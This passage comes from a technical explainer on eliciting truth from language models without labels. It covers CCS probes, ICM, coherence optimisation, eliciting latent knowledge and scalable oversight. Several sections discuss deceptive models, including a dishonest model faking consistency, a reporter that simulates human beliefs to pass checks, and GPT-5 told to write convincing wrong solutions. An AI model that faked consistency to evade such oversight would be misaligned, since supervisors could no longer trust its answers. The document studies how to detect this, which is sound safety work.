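In an appendix, they describe a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "the sun is cold" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "cats are mammals and the sun is cold" must be false. The group that the probe puts it in is therefore the false one.

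This works because "and" behaves like "or" when every truth value is reversed. The combined statement therefore serves the same purpose as a second task that asks for the sum of two bits instead of their XOR. The method relies on the language model representing the truth of combined and simple statements in the same way. It also rules out only the reversal of all answers at once. A feature that tracks a person's beliefs would pass the same test, because someone who thinks the sun is cold and cats aren't mammals also rejects the combined statement.

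### Two theorems about arbitrary features

Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Their first theorem takes an arbitrary property h, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and sets h(q) to 1 if question q has the property and 0 if not. Now let

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

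The two probabilities add up to 1, and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero, the lowest they can be for any probe. The probe's score for "yes" is h(q), so it answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

The second theorem covers probes that aren't certain. It starts with any probe and any target set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the target, replace both its probabilities p with 1 − p, and leave the other questions alone. The new probe gives exactly the target answers, and its corrected loss is the same as before. Farquhar and colleagues write the replacement as an XOR extended to probabilities,

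a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a),

which gives a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. Their construction uses 1 − p, so it needs the corrected loss, while exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ gives the same result under the original one.

The theorem is the XOR argument applied to one question at a time. Each contrast pair is a two-bit XOR task whose answer is always 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit. Because the answer is never 0, a probe can also collapse, reading every pair as (1, 0) and answering "yes" to everything. Subtracting the averages mostly prevents this.

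Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the proof by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised learning can't identify the hidden factors behind images. They also note that their theorems prove a probe with optimal loss exists for every feature, but not that each such probe can be linear or that training will find it. Which feature a probe learns depends on the language model, the prompt and the training method.

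### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They tested three language models, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the difference vectors vary most, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

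The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by their last word instead, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its starting points.

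A probe has to combine the last word with the proposed answer to achieve this. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected only "Shed" would give them the same probability and have a high consistency loss.

| Proposed answer | Last word | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Shed | 1 |
| Negative | Shed | 0 |
| Positive | Banana | 0 |
| Negative | Banana | 1 |

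The probability is the XOR of "the proposed answer is negative" and "the last word is Shed". The intended probe has the same structure, because a proposed answer is true when it matches the review. Replacing "Shed" with "positive review" and "Banana" with "negative review" turns the table into the intended one. The last word and the review's sentiment play identical roles in the loss, and the probe learns whichever stands out more in the activations.

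In other settings the correct answer stood out more. On DBpedia, a dataset for classifying short texts by topic, PCA and k-means found the right answers in Chinchilla despite the added words. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the added words on the film reviews, although CCS sometimes learned them there too.

The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to classify the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. These results don't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only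 checked whether the proposed answer repeated the word Alice used would give the same results.

The third experiment avoids that problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The prompt contains examples in which she names the topic correctly, except when the text is about a company, and describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The researchers had used only the other topics to choose each probe's direction, so these errors didn't come from reversing all the answers.

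This is the best evidence in the paper that CCS can pick up a character's point of view, but it is limited. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect. Burns and colleagues had also trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported every run. Keeping only the lowest-loss run would remove some of the variation, but the theorems give no reason to expect the probe with the lowest loss to be the truthful one.

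Ordinary changes to a prompt also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all three methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally and research the answer carefully. A probe that had found the model's own knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction.

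### How many features behave like truth?

Burns and colleagues built CCS on the idea that few features in a language model satisfy the same consistency properties as truth. If so, researchers could list all the features that do and pick out the one they want. Collin Burns argued separately for making such a list, soon after the paper came out.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree about the number of consistent features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. A person who believes a statement normally rejects its negation, so features that track these beliefs are consistent too. The researchers expect stricter consistency requirements to exclude trivial distractions like "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of other agents. They call this speculation and don't estimate how many belief-tracking features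 a model has.

The theorems can't settle the dispute. Swapping the two probabilities in a pair leaves the loss unchanged in every language model, but whether a model also represents the opinions of a political group, and whether a linear probe can find them, depends on the model. In practice, rival features also differ in how cleanly they separate the statements, so their losses differ, and either feature may have the lower loss.

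The number of rivals may also matter less than what they disagree about. By the earlier bound on label queries, distinguishing eight candidates with yes-or-no labels takes at least three labelled questions, and distinguishing 1,000 takes at least ten. Ten is a small number, but the remaining candidates must disagree on each question, and someone must know the answer. A single rival that matches the truth on every question people can check would be harder to rule out than 1,000 rivals that don't.

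One suggestion for such cases is to use questions that no human can answer. A feature that tracks human opinion should not clearly classify answers to them as true or false, while a feature that tracks the model's own knowledge might. But this test would fail if the model also represented the beliefs of someone who is confident but wrong.

Another open question is whether a model has a single direction for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on the negations of those statements, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the result depends more on the language model than on the probes. It tests this by training probes on plain statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

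### Why probes find prominent features

Schouten and Bloem tested what each term of the CCS loss does by training probes on Llama-2-7b with both terms and with each term alone, from 30 random starting points. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on the five datasets where CCS worked well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
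| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence term was added to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but it also largely determines which feature the probe finds. To make its probabilities extreme, a probe needs a direction in which the activations vary a lot, so the term pulls it towards the most prominent features. In these datasets, the most prominent difference within a pair is often truth, because the researchers constructed the pairs that way.

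This agrees with earlier comparisons. In the original paper, using the top principal component of the difference vectors (PCA) gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, just below the 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

Schouten and Bloem propose a version that makes competition between features visible. It looks for a direction n of length 1 that makes the following sum as negative as possible:

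Σ (n · z⁺)(n · z⁻), summed over all contrast pairs.

A pair contributes −9 if its two texts lie at 3 and −3 along n, but only −0.01 if they lie at 0.1 and −0.1. The sum therefore favors directions along which the two texts lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. Finding the best direction is a standard eigenvalue problem, whose solution doesn't depend on a random start. It also gives a ranked list of further directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. Replacing n with −n changes no term of the sum, so the solution still doesn't indicate which end of each direction is "true".

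If only one eigenvalue is large, as with the Amazon reviews, the data contain one clearly contrasting feature. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on datasets where CCS was unreliable. COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, had two eigenvalues that stood out, and CCS accuracy on it ranged from 51% to 68% depending on the starting point.

Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples and found that the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. It separated "his guests went hungry" from "his guests were gracious", for instance. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The list of candidates was short and useful, as Burns had hoped, but the top candidate was the wrong one. Working out what the two directions meant also required a set of labels and a person to read examples.

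In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the stress tests with more methods and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that the size of the loss depends on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

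They also tested data in which the rival feature was already present. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles that combine many PCA directions, and those didn't solve the problem reliably on other data. The failures affected not only CCS but also methods that prompt the model and probes trained with labels on an easier task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models (2025)* reports that another label-free method did no better than chance when the hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun.

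Subtracting the averages can also remove information about truth. If every solution in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so truth coincides with the last word and the subtraction should remove both. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained them only on correct solutions. The same should happen when every solution is incorrect, but in that case both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

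## What follows for supervising models more capable than their supervisors

Developers shape a language model's behaviour mainly through human judgements of its answers. This works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones, and as models improve, there are more tasks on which people can't. Research on supervising models in such cases is called scalable oversight. Some proposals split a hard task into parts that people can check, while others have models argue against each other. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to judge.

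Internal consistency is an attractive substitute for labels because supervisors can measure it without knowing the answers. If a model classifies both a claim and its negation as true, one of those classifications is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

The earlier argument suggests that a consistency test can't always identify the true answers. Let a be a complete list of a model's answers and U(a) the score the test gives it. Suppose a relabelling σ satisfies U(σ(a)) = U(a) for every list a. If a* is the list of true answers, then a* and σ(a*) get the same score, so the test can't distinguish them, though it can still reject lists that contradict themselves.

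The theorems concern neuro-symbolic networks with fixed rules, so applying them to the supervision of more capable models is an inference. The closest published arguments come from research on language models. As mentioned earlier, Farquhar and colleagues speculate that other agents' beliefs would pass stricter consistency tests too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suspect that a dishonest model can always find some way to look consistent. They argue that if it could not, consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people also rely on assumptions such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. They call their argument "very far from watertight".

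### What pretraining adds

The limit applies only if the test is symmetric, and it may not be for a pretrained language model. A new digit classifier's outputs have no meaning before training, but a language model has already seen the word "true" in a great deal of human text, so exchanging "true" and "false" changes its predictions.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses those predictions to label data. Each example x is a claim, and its label y is "True" or "False". For a set D of labelled examples, the score is

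U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the pretrained model gives a label when the prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Take these four claims, adapted from the paper:

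1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels to be consistent, and so must claims 3 and 4. Four of the 16 possible labellings satisfy this, and I(D) is the same for all four. Mutual predictability is higher for the labelling that marks claims 2 and 4 true, because the pretrained model already associates honesty and correct code with "harmless".

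The algorithm starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
2. Repair any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares their test accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on existing labels and that of CCS, the label-free probe discussed earlier.

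| Task | ICM labels | Existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers that may repeat misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The CCS scores again use the better of the probe's two directions, a choice ICM doesn't need. Five human annotators averaged only 60% on the blog posts, so ICM recovered an ability they lacked.

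The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model matched one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

### Which condition fails

The earlier lemma required symmetric rules, a symmetric objective and a model class closed under the swap. Pretraining makes the objective asymmetric if the objective uses the model's own predictions of meaningful words. On Alpaca, the consistency rule is the XOR of two labels, so reversing every label leaves I(D) unchanged and changes only the sum of log-probabilities.

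Pretraining alone doesn't break the symmetry. CCS also uses a pretrained model, but its probe turns activations into a new number that has no connection to the word "true", so the probe can be reversed without increasing the loss.

Even in ICM, the tie-break can be weak. As a toy model, suppose a language model gives probability 0.99 to the convention that labels mean what they say and 0.01 to the convention that someone has reversed them. Under either convention, it predicts each label correctly with probability 0.9. For n questions, the joint probabilities are

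all labels correct: 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

all labels reversed: 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

With many questions, the correct list is about 99 times as probable as the reversed one, and adding more questions barely changes that ratio. But ICM scores each label given all the others. With ten questions, nine reversed labels make the reversed convention almost certain, so the tenth reversed label gets a probability of about 0.9, as a correct label does in the correct list. The two lists differ in mutual predictability by only a few millionths, so which one the search finds depends mostly on where it starts.

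The usual meaning seems harder to overturn in real models than in the toy model. Eight wrong labels would have been enough to reverse everything in the toy model, but when Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with all wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, give a reason for caution about this benchmark. On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label. The rule doesn't directly reveal which group is true, but it can help a model work that out. For example, it gives the same label to four answers that each name a different city as the biggest in Europe that doesn't host a national government. They can't all be true, so a model can infer from the shared label that all four are false.

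The same researchers found clearer evidence for the role of pretraining. Adding just a few examples with random labels, half "True" and half "False", to the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't favour either direction, so the model must already have had most of the relevant concept and needed only to see the task.

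A simple method that feeds the model's predictions back in as examples and enforces consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. But when the training sets grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels added around ten percentage points of accuracy, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples.

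### A theory of why coherence works

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, also trace the missing supervision to pretraining. They define the coherence of a list of answers as its joint log-probability under the pretrained model. In base 2, the negative of this number is the length in bits of the model's shortest description of the list. They show that when two copies of a model debate by repeatedly revising their arguments in response to each other, the debate searches for coherent answers. ICM does the same in a slightly different form.

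The most coherent list of answers may be wrong. In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses for burgers and for fries. It assigns probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, but the model's own probabilities give it a 70% chance of being wrong.

Their accuracy guarantee applies when training combines labelled questions with a penalty on long descriptions. If the correct answers take B bits to describe and there are N labelled questions, then with probability 1 − δ,

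accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + log₂ e.

For B = 100 and δ = 0.05, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, while 400 labels give no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that under certain conditions optimising coherence works as well without a separate term for labelled questions. Their reason is that the pretrained model already encodes its training data.

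In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to small groups of related maths problems, along with solutions it was told to make incorrect but convincing. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. It assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time, but the honest solutions scored higher on how much the solutions in each group made one another more predictable.

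This is good evidence that coherence can expose errors the judge can't see directly, but GPT-5 wasn't instructed to make its errors fit together. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal would detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

### Truth and human belief

The meaning that breaks the tie comes from human text, so it may be closer to "what people believe" than to "what is true". The two differ where people share a mistake, and there the mistaken view may be easier to predict. If the truth takes 100 bits to describe and a popular error takes 60, the model assigns the error 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the probability of the truth.

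Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent but false views score poorly because they contradict the pretraining data. They add that false ideologies have usually failed because they clashed with new observations. But new observations are outside information, so this reply supports coherence combined with evidence more than coherence alone. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the available signals determine a unique answer.

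The ICM results don't settle the matter. Guessing an author's gender is difficult for people, but there is no detailed and widely shared wrong answer for a model to copy. TruthfulQA does contain popular errors, but people have already identified them, so human text also contains the corrections. Alpaca's correct answers are the majority vote of four people. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because salient human beliefs can be consistent but wrong.

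Christiano and colleagues examined this problem in 2021 with a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To do this well, the predictor has to represent what happens in the vault, including any interference with the camera. The developers add a reporter, a second network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter only on scenes that people fully understand.

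Two kinds of reporter would give perfect answers in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
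| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels. If people label a scene like the third, they write "still there", which rewards the human simulator. Human mistakes in the labels generally favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

This ambiguity is more like the shortcuts that come from incomplete data than like the XOR flip. A correct label for the third row would remove it, just as two extra sums removed the shortcut in the toy addition task, but nobody can supply that label. A consistency test doesn't replace the label if the simulated person's beliefs are also consistent. It would help if those beliefs contained a contradiction that the test could find, or if faking consistency took more computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues consider the second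 possibility open.

### Three stress tests from February 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks for label-free methods are too easy in three ways: truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested label-free methods on them.

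They gave each method a pretrained Llama 3.1 model, unlabelled examples of the hard task and, for some methods, labelled examples of an easy one. The label-free methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which reuses a model's predictions as examples in its next prompt. The easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and applied it unchanged to the hard task. Methods trained on the correct labels for the hard task showed what was achievable.

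For most tasks, the measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each label-free probe, the researchers again reported the score for the better direction.

The first challenge is that another feature can be more prominent than truth. The researchers also used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The prompt's wording was clear, but it didn't determine which feature the methods found.

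The second is imbalance, since nearly all the available examples in most safety applications are harmless. The Ctrl-Z dataset contains sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these examples, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model when the data was balanced.

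The third challenge is questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and looked for methods that were confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Let G be the scores on the maths and P the scores on the politics. Relative confidence is the share of the total variance that comes from variation within the maths scores:

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²].

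Relative confidence is 100% if the maths scores are evenly split between 1 and −1 and every political statement scores 0. It is 50% if the political scores are also evenly split between 1 and −1. Some label-free and easy-to-hard methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%.

The same researchers' March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that some methods went wrong by learning to separate maths from politics, and that bootstrapping came to classify every politically liberal answer as correct.

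The first hope is to combine many predictors. One version takes 128 or 256 probes and adds them one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the current group on most examples. This makes the probes agree, but reversing the first one would reverse the whole group, so the vote can't determine which of the two answers means "true".

A second possible solution is to combine label-free training with labelled easy questions. One method adds the CCS loss to an ordinary loss on the easy questions. Another weights each probe by how well it does on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5.

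These methods sometimes helped, but none did so reliably. The PCA ensembles that worked on LIAR, for example, failed on Civil Comments. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against.

### What trusted labels on easy questions can settle

Trusted labels on easy questions are outside information, so they can be used to choose between sets of answers that are equally consistent. If the only alternative to the truth is its complete reversal, one correct label is enough in principle. But the label helps on hard questions only if the model represents truth the same way for easy and hard questions. A probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 at recognising malicious commands in Ctrl-Z, which is encouraging. The score of 0.67 on the smaller model shows that this transfer isn't automatic.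 According to a remark posted with the study by Shrivastava and colleagues, training on easy data also works less well when the hard data are very different.

The labels must also distinguish the true answer from what people believe, and this requirement is harder to meet. Let t(q) be the true answer to question q and b(q) the answer people believe. Training on a set E of easy questions rules out b only if b(q) ≠ t(q) for at least one question in E. But developers choose easy questions because people answer them correctly, so b(q) = t(q) throughout E. More labels of the same kind therefore can't exclude the human simulator, which answers b(q). The earlier bounds on label queries don't help either, since they assume someone can label a question on which the candidates disagree.

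Developers can test part of this gap by letting non-experts choose and label the easy questions, then having experts check the model on harder ones. Success would show that the model doesn't merely repeat what non-experts believe, though it could still be repeating what experts believe. Some questions can be checked later, when a forecast comes due or someone runs an experiment, and those answers can separate the truth from what people believed beforehand.

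Partial knowledge can help too. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers multiple-choice questions that no single person can answer but on which a specialist can rule out an option in their own field. Suppose there are K options and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A model with accuracy A then picks the excluded option with probability

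r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options, a model that picks the excluded one 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%, even though nobody has identified any correct answers. Each exclusion carries less information than an ordinary label, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes about 3.9 times as many in this example. Unlike a consistency score, this estimate changes when a model swaps right and wrong answers, because the specialists base their exclusions on the subject matter. The estimate depends on those exclusions being correct, and a mistake that all the specialists in a field share would bias it.
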